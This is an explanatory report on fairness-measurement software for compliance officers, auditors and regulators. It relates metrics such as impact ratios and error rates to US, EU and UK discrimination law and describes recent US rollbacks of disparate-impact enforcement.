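# Fairness analysis software for regulators and compliance officers: what discrimination law requires of it

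## What do fairness tools measure, and who relies on the results?

A fairness tool is software that measures differences between groups of people in a decision system's data, outputs or errors, and sometimes reduces those differences. The decision system might screen job applications, price insurance policies, approve loans or select benefit claims for checking. The tool usually groups people by a protected trait, which is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age, religion or disability, that the law restricts as a basis for treating people differently.

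Most of these tools came out of machine-learning research, and *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the majority of existing toolkits as built for data scientists. Yet many of the people who now have to act on the results work in compliance departments, audit firms, regulators and legislatures. They want to know whether a system discriminates unlawfully, but the software gives them rates and ratios.

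### What goes in and what comes out

The usual input is a table with one row per person and three columns: what the system decided, what turned out to be true, and which group the person belongs to. In hiring, the columns might record whether the system recommended an applicant for interview, whether the applicant was qualified, and the applicant's sex or ethnicity. *Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023) describes an open-source library, begun at Microsoft in 2018, that works this way. The library splits the rows by group, calculates the same statistic for each group, and reports the gap as a difference or a ratio. It can also draw charts, including one that plots several candidate models by performance and fairness, so that a developer can see how much less accurate a fairer model would be.

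All three columns involve choices that someone makes before the software runs. For example, the finding can depend on how finely someone divides the applicants into groups. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which implements a city law on automated hiring tools, contains a made-up set of audit results. When the applicants are split by sex, women's selection rate is about 98% of men's. When the same applicants are split by both sex and ethnicity, the selection rate for the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women is only 79% of the highest group's. Seven of these women were selected, and one more selection would have raised the figure to about 90%.

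The decision column is simple when a system outputs yes or no. Many systems output scores instead, so someone must pick a cut-off. The New York rule sets the cut-off at the median score of the whole sample and is based on the share of each group that scores above it, even if the employer's real cut-off is far from the median.

The outcome column causes the most trouble, because employers seldom learn whether the people they turned away would have done the job well. *Fairness*, a chapter in a machine learning textbook, notes that wrongly rejected cases are in general notoriously hard to measure once a system is in use. It also warns that human judgments used as the "truth" may carry the bias the tool is supposed to detect.

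### A worked example

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications and uses a system to recommend applicants for interview. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the employer knows who is qualified. Group A has 600 applicants, 300 of them qualified. The system recommends 300 of the 600, and 240 of those it recommends are qualified. Group B has 400 applicants, 150 of them qualified. The system recommends 150 of the 400, and 120 of those it recommends are qualified. Every applicant falls into one of four cells, depending on whether they are qualified and whether the system recommends them.

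| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and recommended (true positives) | 240 | 120 |
| Unqualified but recommended (false positives) | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified but not recommended (false negatives) | 60 | 30 |
| Unqualified and not recommended (true negatives) | 240 | 220 |
| All applicants | 600 | 400 |

The basic metrics are all fractions built from these cells.

| Metric | Formula | Group A | Group B |
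|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | recommended ÷ all applicants | 300/600 = 50% | 150/400 = 37.5% |
| Impact ratio | group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| True positive rate | qualified and recommended ÷ all qualified | 240/300 = 0.8 | 120/150 = 0.8 |
| False positive rate | unqualified but recommended ÷ all unqualified | 60/300 = 20% | 30/250 = 12% |
| Precision | qualified and recommended ÷ all recommended | 240/300 = 0.8 | 120/150 = 0.8 |

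The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome. Dividing group B's rate by group A's gives the impact ratio, 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. Ten more recommendations in group B would raise the ratio to exactly 0.8. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the rule is a heuristic and not the legal standard for discrimination.

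The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the system recommends, while precision is the share of recommended applicants who are qualified. The two fractions are equal here only because the system happens to recommend as many people in each group as are qualified. Each measure is also the same for both groups, so a qualified applicant has the same chance of a recommendation in either group, and a recruiter will find that four in five recommended applicants are qualified, whichever group they come from.

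The false positive rate, the share of unqualified applicants who get through, is 20% in group A and 12% in group B. A false positive in medicine or policing usually harms the person concerned, but in hiring it benefits the applicant, so the higher rate favors unqualified applicants in group A.

The same set of decisions therefore passes some tests and fails others. It fails "demographic parity", the data scientists' name for equal selection rates. It passes "equal opportunity", which compares only how often qualified people are rejected, but fails "equalised odds", which requires both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. A vendor could correctly cite the two 0.8s in a brochure, and a claimant's lawyer could correctly cite the 0.75 in a complaint.

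Better engineering would not remove the conflict. The metrics are tied together by an identity:

false positive rate = (qualified ÷ unqualified) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision) × true positive rate

For group A this gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.12. If the groups differ in the proportion of qualified applicants, a system with equal precision and equal true positive rates must have unequal false positive rates, unless it never recommends an unqualified person. Someone therefore has to decide which of these measures should be equal across groups. Verheyden and colleagues describe choosing a metric as a value judgment, which seems to me only partly right, because a statute may already determine part of the choice.

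A system is calibrated across groups if applicants with the same score are equally likely to be qualified, whichever group they belong to. If 50 applicants from group A and 40 from group B all score 0.7, about 35 and 28 of them, respectively, should be qualified. The example gives only yes-or-no recommendations, not scores, so it permits only a crude version of this check. A recommendation means the same thing in both groups, since 80% of recommended applicants in each are qualified, but a rejection does not, since 20% of rejected applicants are qualified in group A and 12% in group B. According to *seeBias* (2025), a paper presenting a newer tool, widely used toolkits such as Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 do not directly implement calibration checks, so their reports may omit calibration.

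Every measure except the selection rate and the impact ratio depends on who is judged qualified. Suppose the assessors underrated group B, and 50 of the rejected applicants they marked as unqualified could have done the job. Group B then has 200 qualified applicants, of whom the system selected 120, so the group's true positive rate is 0.6. The software would still report 0.8 for both groups. The impact ratio would not change, because it does not use judgments of merit, but for the same reason it does not account for any real difference in qualifications.

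Some tools also produce an adjusted model. They can alter the training data, add a fairness constraint to the training, or change only how the model's scores are used. The last method often means a separate cut-off for each group. In the example, equalising selection rates by moving only group B's cut-off would mean selecting 200 of that group's applicants. Only 150 are qualified, so precision in that group would fall to 0.75 at best. Microsoft's *Fairlearn* (2020), a white paper on the library's early version, cautions that using a sensitive trait at the moment of decision may be inappropriate or, in some domains, illegal. A compliance officer should therefore treat applying an adjustment as a legal decision.

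### Who uses the numbers, and what they can see

A compliance officer has to decide whether the organisation may start or keep using a system. This officer usually has better access than anyone else outside the development team, and can normally obtain the organisation's own decision records and whatever data it holds on protected traits. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a catalogue of 390 audit tools and interviews with 35 practitioners, notes that internal audits get better access and cooperation than external ones but can end in false assurance.

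A compliance officer's access to a system depends largely on who built it. The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. An officer at the provider can ask the engineers for the model and its training data, while one at a deployer may have only a contract, a login and the vendor's summary. Before launch, a deployer also has no decisions of its own to examine, so New York's rule lets a first-time user rely on other employers' records or on test data. The resulting impact ratios may not hold for the new user, because they depend on who applied as well as on how the system sorted them.

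An outside auditor deciding whether to sign a report needs to know where the figures came from. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection excludes as auditors anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. An auditor who meets these conditions may still have no access to the tool. In one example in the department's rule, the vendor collects selection records from several employers and passes them to the auditor. An auditor can calculate every required ratio from such records without using the tool.

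There is some dispute over how much more an auditor needs. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's bare structure and the finished model. They argue that only the last gives firm evidence about the system in use, because the same data and procedure can yield models that behave quite differently. Their minimum is "black-box" access, which lets the auditor choose inputs and observe the outputs. An auditor could then submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's sex, a test that records of past decisions cannot replace.

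Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors also need access to the model's internal workings and to "outside-the-box" material such as documentation, code and the developer's own test results. Their disagreement with Cen and Alur is narrower than the title suggests, because Cen and Alur also accept that black-box tests reveal nothing about developers' intentions and often need supplementing. In a discrimination inquiry, the documents may matter as much as the model, since they can show which alternatives the developer considered and why it rejected them.

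A regulator choosing whom to investigate may have only complaints, press reports and whatever the law obliges companies to publish. It can use an impact ratio to screen companies, and can tolerate some false alarms if the serious cases rank near the top. But the figures must be comparable across companies. Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 published New York audits and found missing demographic data and results pooled in unclear ways, either of which could lead a regulator to investigate the wrong employer first.

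Once an investigation begins, a regulator may have the legal power to demand data and documents. Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, which include many hiring tools, must give the supervising authority full access to documentation and to training, validation and testing data, where relevant and limited to what the authority's task requires, according to the European Commission's *Article 74* page. The authority can get source code only by making a reasoned request. It must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and must first have exhausted the checks that data and documents allow, or found them insufficient. After amendments in July 2026, the rules for high-risk systems in employment and essential services apply only from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a briefing by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

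None of these provisions gives a regulator the hiring records of the employer that deployed the system. Training data can show how the provider built the system, but the regulator needs the employer's log of decisions and a record of each applicant's group to calculate selection rates for real applicants.

A policy maker writing a rule typically sees no individual system, and works from research, published totals and submissions from interested parties. Of the four users, policy makers make the most consequential choices, because their rules determine what everyone else measures. The system in the example would pass a rule that required equal true positive rates but fail one that required an impact ratio of at least 0.8. New York's department published two drafts and held two hearings before settling its rule. During that process, it revised the calculation for tools that give scores, allowed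 auditors to leave very small groups out of the impact ratios, and required them to report how many people had no recorded sex or ethnicity.

*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten bias tests to ten leading AI models. The tests consistently found bias, but their rankings of the models were statistically indistinguishable from random. This suggests that if a rule requires "a bias test" without specifying which one, buyers will not be able to rely on the scores to compare products. The result does not discredit impact ratios, because the tests used prompts and questionnaires rather than records of real hiring decisions.

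None of the four users can tell from these statistics alone whether a legal duty has been met. Weerts and colleagues describe AI fairness as "related to, but distinct from anti-discrimination laws", and Fairlearn's documentation avoids legal vocabulary for that reason. The employer in the example can calculate an impact ratio of 0.75 without knowing whether it has broken the law, and equal true positive rates do not establish that it has complied.

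## What must be shown to prove discrimination?

Discrimination law in the United States and Europe gives claimants two main routes. In disparate treatment, as American lawyers call it, the claimant proves that a decision maker treated someone worse because of a protected trait. In disparate impact, the claimant proves that a rule for everybody disadvantages one group more than others, and the decision maker then has to justify the rule. The nearest European equivalents are direct and indirect discrimination. Each route has several steps that need different evidence, so an impact ratio of 0.75 may be enough for one step and of little use at the next.

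American law also varies by sector. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a textbook chapter, lists separate federal statutes for employment, housing, credit and disability, each with its own protected traits. The credit statute covers marital status, but the employment statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, does not. These statutes apply whether or not the decision maker uses machine learning. Courts have borrowed from Title VII in other sectors, so this section starts with its tests.

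### Disparate treatment

Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait. Under Title VII (U.S. Code, *Title 42, § 2000e–2*), an employer may not refuse to hire a person "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". The claimant therefore has to prove that the trait was one of the employer's reasons, but not that it was the only one or that the employer was hostile. Since 1991, it has been enough to show that the trait was "a motivating factor", although an employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway can limit the remedies.

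Sometimes the proof is direct, such as an email, or a line of code that lowers women's scores. More often it is circumstantial, and courts use a test from the 1973 Supreme Court case *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (Federal Judicial Center, 2012). The applicant first shows that she belongs to a protected group, that she applied and was qualified, that the employer rejected her, and that it kept looking for people with similar qualifications. This makes a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to require the employer to give a lawful reason for rejecting her. The employer does not have to prove that reason. The applicant then has to persuade the court that it is a pretext.

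An employer that relied on software may be able to give no reason for rejecting an applicant except that she scored below the cut-off. To challenge that reason, she needs the inputs and logs behind the score, and usually a comparator, the person or group with whom the court compares her. A black-box auditor can supply a very close comparator by submitting paired applications that are identical except for sex. If the scores differ, sex, or something the system infers from it, affected the result. Matching scores are weaker evidence that sex had no effect, because the system may be responding to details the tester did not vary, such as a women's college or a career break. Group statistics are mostly supporting evidence here, though in a class claim a large unexplained gap can support an inference of deliberate discrimination.

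Title VII's defences to intentional discrimination are narrow. An employer may select by religion, sex or national origin where this is a genuine qualification "reasonably necessary" to the business, but there is no such exception for race or color. Title VII also rules out business necessity as a defence. An employer that gave a hiring model race as an input could not defend this by showing that it made the model more accurate.

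### Disparate impact

In law, a neutral practice has a disparate impact if it harms a protected group disproportionately and lacks sufficient justification. The theory comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Until 1965, Duke Power confined Black workers at a North Carolina power station to the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four departments. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, the company began requiring new recruits to those four departments to pass two aptitude tests as well as hold a high school diploma. It set the pass marks near the national median for high school graduates, so the tests would have screened out about half of them.

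The Court's opinion cited figures from the census and from another case, not from Duke Power's own applicants. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had completed high school, against 12% of Black men. In the other case, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used. The impact ratios are about 0.35 for the diploma and 0.10 for the tests.

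The lower courts had found no racial purpose behind the requirements, and the company was paying two-thirds of the tuition for undereducated employees to get high school training. The U.S. Supreme Court did not dispute the company's good intentions, but held that they did not make the requirements lawful. Congress had aimed the Act at the consequences of employment practices as well as their motives, and had required the employer to show a "manifest relationship" between each requirement and the job. Duke Power had not meaningfully studied that relationship, and its own records suggested there was none. Employees without diplomas were performing satisfactorily, and white non-graduates were promoted almost in proportion to their share of the white workforce.

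In American law, intent matters to a claim of disparate treatment, which concerns the employer's reasons, but not to a claim of disparate impact, which concerns unnecessary barriers. A diploma requirement, for example, excludes the same people whatever the employer intended. A vendor's assurance that its model "does not use race" therefore partly answers a disparate treatment claim but does not answer a disparate impact claim.

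Congress wrote the disparate impact theory into Title VII with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, after the Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). Federal agencies have retreated from enforcing the theory since 2025, but private claimants can still sue. The claimant must first show that the employer "uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact". An overall gap in hiring is not enough if the claimant could have separated the process into its parts.

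Suppose that, in the worked example, managers interviewed all 300 people the system recommended from group A and all 150 from group B, then hired 90 and 45 of them. The overall hiring rates are 15% and 11.25% of applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.75. At the interview stage, managers hired 30% of each group, a ratio of 1. The whole gap arose when the system sorted the applications, so the system is the practice to challenge. If the managers had caused the gap, an audit of the software alone would have missed it. A fairness tool for Title VII work must therefore calculate rates for each stage.

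If a claimant can show that the elements of the process "are not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the process as one practice. A claimant could argue that this describes a machine-learning model, in which hundreds of inputs interact. The employer would reply that an engineer can rerun the model without a given input and see what changes. Usually only the employer has the access needed to run this test.

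Once the claimant has shown the impact, the employer must prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". This is a heavier burden than in a disparate-treatment case, where the employer only has to state a reason. The usual evidence is a study of whether scores predict job performance. The employer does not have to justify the practice if it shows that the practice did not cause the impact.

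An employer that proves necessity can still lose if the claimant shows that it refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same legitimate purpose with less harm to the protected group. With software, evidence about alternatives may already exist. A developer's chart comparing candidate models by accuracy and fairness, like those Fairlearn draws, could show a court whether a fairer model performed almost as well. Because the chart may be used in court, a compliance officer should keep a record of why the developer chose one model over the others.

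#### Fixing the numbers can itself be unlawful

A section that Congress added to the U.S. Code in 1991 makes it unlawful to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that finds a poor impact ratio therefore cannot lawfully give group B a lower cut-off on such a test, even though some fairness tools allow it.

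Throwing out the results is also risky. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of firefighter promotion exams after white candidates did better than minority candidates, because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII, because the city had acted on race without a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would lose such a suit. A low ratio was not enough, since the city could still have won by showing that the exams were job-related and that no equally good alternative existed.

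An employer therefore has more room to make changes before a system goes into use than afterwards. It can compare models, drop an irrelevant requirement or recruit more widely without changing the result of anyone who has already taken the test. A tool should at least disable group-specific cut-offs when the user says the system selects people for jobs in the United States.

### How strong must the causal link be?

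The U.S. Supreme Court's *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015) confirmed that claimants can use disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, but emphasized causation. A Texas agency that distributed federal tax credits for low-income housing had approved them for 49.7% of the proposed non-elderly units in areas where fewer than 10% of residents were white, and for 37.4% in areas where at least 90% were. A non-profit group argued that this kept Dallas segregated. The second rate is about 0.75 of the first, close to the ratio in the worked example, and the trial court accepted the figures as part of a prima facie case.

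The Supreme Court held that a claim based on a statistical disparity must fail if the claimant cannot point to a policy that caused the disparity. The claim could fail, for example, because federal law might have left the agency little choice, or because a single decision about where to build might not be a policy. The Court worried that without a "robust causality requirement" defendants would be liable for disparities they had not created and would adopt racial quotas to protect themselves.

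The robust causation requirement can end a case before anyone analyses any data. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a claim against Dallas-area landlords who declined to take tenants with housing vouchers. According to Justia's summary of *Inclusive Communities Project, Inc. v. Lincoln Property Co* (2019), the court upheld the dismissal because the complaint did not allege facts that could establish robust causation. The court also read the Supreme Court's language as stricter than the housing department's own regulation.

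Morris-Sammons (2025), in *Pleading for Housing Justice*, argues that the requirement has led courts to ignore the history of segregation when they assess its present effects. *Griggs* partly supports this criticism. Duke Power did not create the gap in high school completion, which the Court connected with inferior education in segregated schools, but the company was still liable for a diploma requirement that turned the gap into exclusion from jobs. A court that asked only who had created the gap might have ruled for Duke Power.

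The same argument could arise over a hiring system. In the worked example, the system recommends half of group A's applicants and 37.5% of group B's, which are exactly the shares who are qualified. The employer would say that the difference in qualifications caused the gap. The claimant would say that the system's definition of "qualified" caused it, and that the employer must justify that definition. Software can show how far the gap shrinks when the definition changes, but it cannot establish which of these is the legal cause. A scoring rule that an employer applies to every applicant is plainly a policy, which gives claimants an advantage they would not have in challenging a decision about where to build.

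### Direct and indirect discrimination in the European Union

EU directives define direct and indirect discrimination. Under Directive 2000/43, which covers race and ethnic origin, direct discrimination means treating a person worse, because of racial or ethnic origin, than someone else in a comparable situation is, has been or would be treated. The comparator can therefore be hypothetical. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it is objectively justified.

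The Court of Justice of the European Union considered both definitions in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015). In 1999 and 2000 the electricity company CHEZ put the meters in a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa, Bulgaria, on pylons six to seven metres above the ground. In other districts the meters were at about 1.7 metres. CHEZ said it wanted to stop tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop in the district, could not read her meter and suspected that the company was overcharging her.

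The practice would be direct discrimination, the Court held, if CHEZ had introduced or maintained it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most of the residents. Origin had to determine the decision, but did not have to be the only reason. CHEZ used high meters only in districts known to be mainly Roma, and had said in other cases that Roma people committed most of the tampering. The national court could count both facts as evidence. If it found direct discrimination, CHEZ could not argue that the policy was worthwhile. The directive's exceptions cover genuine occupational requirements and positive action, and neither was relevant. (EU law is more permissive about age, where a separate directive allows justification even for direct discrimination.)

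Even if the national court did not find that ethnic origin was the reason for the policy, the policy could still be indirect discrimination. The disadvantage did not have to be especially serious, as long as the policy affected Roma people in considerably greater proportions. A court using statistics must still decide when a difference is more than chance.

Much depended on which customers the district was compared with. According to EU Law Analysis (2015), CHEZ wanted the court to compare the district only with others that had similar levels of interference with meters. The Court instead treated all of the company's customers in the urban area as being in a comparable situation regarding access to a meter. An analyst who "controls for" tampering is making the comparison that CHEZ wanted. In a case like this one, that adjustment would settle a disputed legal question in the company's favour,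 though statisticians may regard it as routine. A tool should show the gap before and after each such control and make the user record the reason for using it.

#### Justifying an indirect disadvantage

The test for justification comes from *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Webers Von Hartz*, a 1986 case about a German department store that restricted part-time workers' access to its occupational pension. The rule did not mention sex but affected far more women than men. The Court of Justice held that the store could justify the rule by showing that it met a real business need and was appropriate and necessary for achieving its objective.

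In *CHEZ*, the Court of Justice of the European Union broke this down into several demanding questions. Preventing fraud and protecting safety were legitimate aims, but CHEZ had to prove that tampering had occurred, how much, and why a major risk remained some 25 years later. It could not just call the problem "common knowledge". High meters were probably an appropriate way to prevent tampering, but they were not necessary if a less restrictive method would work, and Bulgaria's anti-discrimination commission had pointed out that other electricity companies had returned their meters to normal height. Even if no other method worked as well, the national court had to ask whether the harm was out of proportion to the aim, because the policy stigmatised a whole district, including the many residents who had done nothing wrong.

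That last question has no clear counterpart in Title VII's three steps. If an employer's practice is necessary and the claimant has no workable alternative, the employer can win in the United States but may still lose in Europe because the practice does too much harm. The burden of proof also differs, since the American claimant must establish the alternative, whereas the European respondent must show that its measure is necessary.

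The Court thought the policy probably could not be justified, but left the decision to the Bulgarian court. There was no final ruling. Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v. CEZ Electricity* reports that the company agreed to move the meters to an acceptable height before the Bulgarian court could rule.

#### Why proxies blur the line

A proxy is a factor that stands in for a protected trait, as a postcode may stand in for ethnicity. Suppose an insurer charges more in ten postcodes where most residents are Roma. If its managers picked the postcodes because Roma people live there, this is direct discrimination. If they picked them from claims records without regard to ethnicity, the discrimination is more likely to be indirect, and the insurer can try to justify the price. The correlation between postcode and ethnicity is the same in both cases, so a correlation table cannot show which one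 occurred.

In *CHEZ* the Court described a neutral criterion as one based on factors "different from and not equivalent to the protected characteristic". A proxy can therefore be so close to the trait that using it is direct discrimination whatever the reason. Pregnancy is the standard example, since EU law treats refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant as direct sex discrimination. A postcode where 60% of residents belong to one group is much harder to classify. McCrudden, in *The New Architecture of EU Equality Law after CHEZ*, asks whether the judgment redrew the boundary between direct and indirect discrimination altogether.

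Machine learning makes the question harder, because a model can learn to penalise a postcode without anyone choosing to do so. *CHEZ* concerned a policy that people had adopted, and it is not obvious what counts as the "reason" for a learned pattern. But the judgment covers measures that a company maintains as well as those it introduces. Once a fairness report has shown that postcode is a proxy for a protected trait, the company will have to explain why it kept using postcodes. A useful report would therefore list the inputs that best predict each protected trait, and record who reviewed them and what they decided.

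### How secrecy can shift the burden of proof

In the EU, a claimant has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the respondent's secrecy can help to establish that presumption. The burden of proof then shifts to the respondent, who has to prove that there was no discrimination. In an American disparate-treatment case, by contrast, the employer only has to state a reason.

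The Danish company Danfoss paid its employees individual supplements. ICLR's *Handels-og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening* (1991), a report of the case, records that only the employer knew the criteria for these supplements and that women earned less than men on average. A woman could see that she earned less, but not which criterion was responsible. The Court of Justice held that when a pay system totally lacked transparency, a difference in average pay across a relatively large number of employees was enough to put the burden of proof on the employer. A summary by the Czech government's department for compatibility with European law (Odbor kompatibility s právem ES) notes that the Court relied on an earlier case in which it had condemned an opaque recruitment system for preventing judicial supervision.

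In *Meister*, decided in 2012, a single applicant had no averages to rely on. A German company twice rejected Galina Meister, a software developer of Russian origin, without an interview, and would not tell her whether it had hired somebody else. The Court of Justice held that she had no right to the information, but that a national court could consider the refusal when deciding whether to presume discrimination. The Court repeated the principle in *CHEZ*, where the company had also failed to produce evidence of tampering when the national court asked for it.

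Secrecy alone does not prove a claim. In *Danfoss* there was also a pay gap, and in *Meister* the refusal was one fact among several. Still, a company that uses a scoring system it cannot explain is in a position much like that of the employer in *Danfoss*. If the provider treats the model as a trade secret, the deployer may have to prove that the system does not discriminate without the means to do so. American claimants are worse placed, because they can usually obtain documents through disclosure only after the court has refused to dismiss the claim. The claimants against the Dallas landlords never got that far. For European use, a tool should store the model version, inputs, score and cut-off behind each decision, so that the deployer has records to disclose.

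### The main difference in the United Kingdom

The UK's Equality Act 2010 keeps the European structure but adds a requirement for indirect discrimination. The claimant has to show not only that the practice puts her group at a particular disadvantage, but that it puts, or would put, her personally at that disadvantage. She therefore needs her own record from the system as well as the group figures. If a test rejects women more often than men but she passed it and failed the interview, she cannot rely on the figures for the test. Once she has shown both disadvantages, the employer has to show that the practice is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

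The UK Act originally also required the claimant to share the group's protected trait. Nikolova would have failed that requirement because she was not Roma. Mondaq's *Indirect discrimination claim may be brought* explains that the Court of Justice let her rely on the disadvantage to her Roma neighbours because it affected her too. Since January 2024, the Act has had a similar rule for people who suffer substantively the same disadvantage as the protected group.

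### From the legal claim to the metric

The table separates the part of each step that an analyst can measure from the part that a lawyer or court has to decide.

| Legal step | What data can show | What needs legal judgement |
|---|---|---|
| US disparate treatment: the trait was a motivating factor | Whether the score changes when only the trait changes; how the system scored similar applicants | Whether the employer's stated reason is a pretext; whether an exception applies |
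| US disparate impact: a particular practice causes a disparity | Selection rates and impact ratios at each stage; results with one component removed | What counts as one practice; whether the causal link is strong enough |
| US disparate impact: the practice is job-related and necessary | How well scores predict performance | Whether that measure of performance matters for the job; whether the prediction is good enough |
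| US disparate impact: a less discriminatory alternative exists | Accuracy and impact ratios of other models or rules | Whether the alternative meets the employer's legitimate needs; whether the employer refused it |
| EU direct discrimination: less favourable treatment because of the trait | Where and to whom the practice applies; how closely each input tracks the trait | Who is in a comparable situation; whether a proxy is equivalent to the trait |
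| EU indirect discrimination: a neutral practice causes particular disadvantage | The proportion of each group that the practice affects | Which groups to compare; which factors to control for |
| EU indirect discrimination: the practice is justified | The size of the problem; how well this measure and milder ones reduce it | Whether the aim is legitimate; whether the harm is proportionate |
| EU burden of proof: the facts support a presumption | Gaps in outcomes; a log of what the respondent disclosed or withheld | Whether the facts together are enough to shift the burden |
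| UK indirect discrimination: the claimant shares the disadvantage | The claimant's own inputs, scores and result at each stage | Whether her disadvantage is the same as the group's |

A fairness tool for regulators and compliance officers should identify the legal claim before calculating any metric. Users should first enter the country, sector, protected trait and type of claim, then the practice and the comparator. For a disparate-impact claim against the employer in the worked example, the tool would use the impact ratio of 0.75, broken down by stage. For a disparate-treatment claim about the same system, it would use paired applications and a list of the model's inputs, with the ratio as background evidence.

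## Which laws require a bias test, and which leave the method open?

Under Title VII, a court could hold the employer in the worked example liable for its impact ratio of 0.75 if the employer cannot justify it, but the statute does not require the employer to calculate the ratio. Most discrimination law similarly attaches liability to a result and leaves organisations to decide whether and how to look for it.

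A few rules prescribe how to calculate bias. New York City prescribes this for certain hiring tools, and Colorado has drafted regression tests for life insurers. Other rules require a process and documents, such as a record of how a developer checked its training data, but don't specify a metric or a pass mark. The EU AI Act is the most extensive of these.

Under a liability rule, the other side can choose its argument, so the software needs to run several analyses on the same data. Where the law prescribes a calculation, the software must follow that formula even if a statistician would prefer another. Under a process rule, the software mainly has to keep good records.

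### The US federal retreat from disparate impact

President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025 aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order directs all agencies to give such cases low priority and to review pending investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments. It also directs the attorney general to repeal or amend regulations that provide for disparate-impact liability under Title VI, the ban on race discrimination in federally funded programmes. The National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* adds that the attorney general must consider whether federal law overrides state laws on disparate impact.

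An executive order can direct agencies but cannot amend a statute. The agency actions that followed differ a good deal in legal effect.

#### Employment investigations

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, stopped investigating claims based only on disparate impact. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes a memorandum of 15 September 2025 that gave field offices until the end of the month to close all such charges. The workers received letters allowing them to sue on their own.

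One of them was Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver. She had complained that strict delivery quotas made it difficult or impossible to use a bathroom during a shift, and that this was worse for women. She sued the EEOC for closing her case. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Wins Dismissal of Amazon Worker's Disparate Impact Lawsuit* (2025) reports that a federal judge dismissed the suit for lack of standing because she had not shown that the closure injured her in a way a court could remedy.

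Workers can still sue employers after that ruling. But the EEOC can demand an employer's records before any lawsuit begins, while a private claimant usually has to survive a motion to dismiss before getting them. For someone rejected by an opaque hiring system, losing the EEOC's investigation may matter more than any change in doctrine.

#### Credit

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had recognised disparate impact since 1977 under the name "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in a rule it published on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

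The new text of Regulation B still covers some proxies. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* explains that a neutral criterion counts as discrimination if a lender designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected trait. A lender whose model uses postcodes could therefore leave a large racial gap unexplained without breaching the regulation, unless there is evidence that someone chose postcodes for that purpose.

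Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) reports that the first was filed in Washington on 27 May 2026, and that its plaintiffs include two housing and community groups, the statistical consultancy BLDS, and the software developer SolasAI. The two companies also have a commercial interest, since lenders pay for this kind of analysis. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while she considers it, and written arguments continue until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on 29 October, which Rouzer announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

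The rule changes the CFPB's interpretation of the Act but not the Act itself, so a borrower can still bring a disparate-impact claim. She would have to persuade a court that the CFPB is wrong, but since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute.

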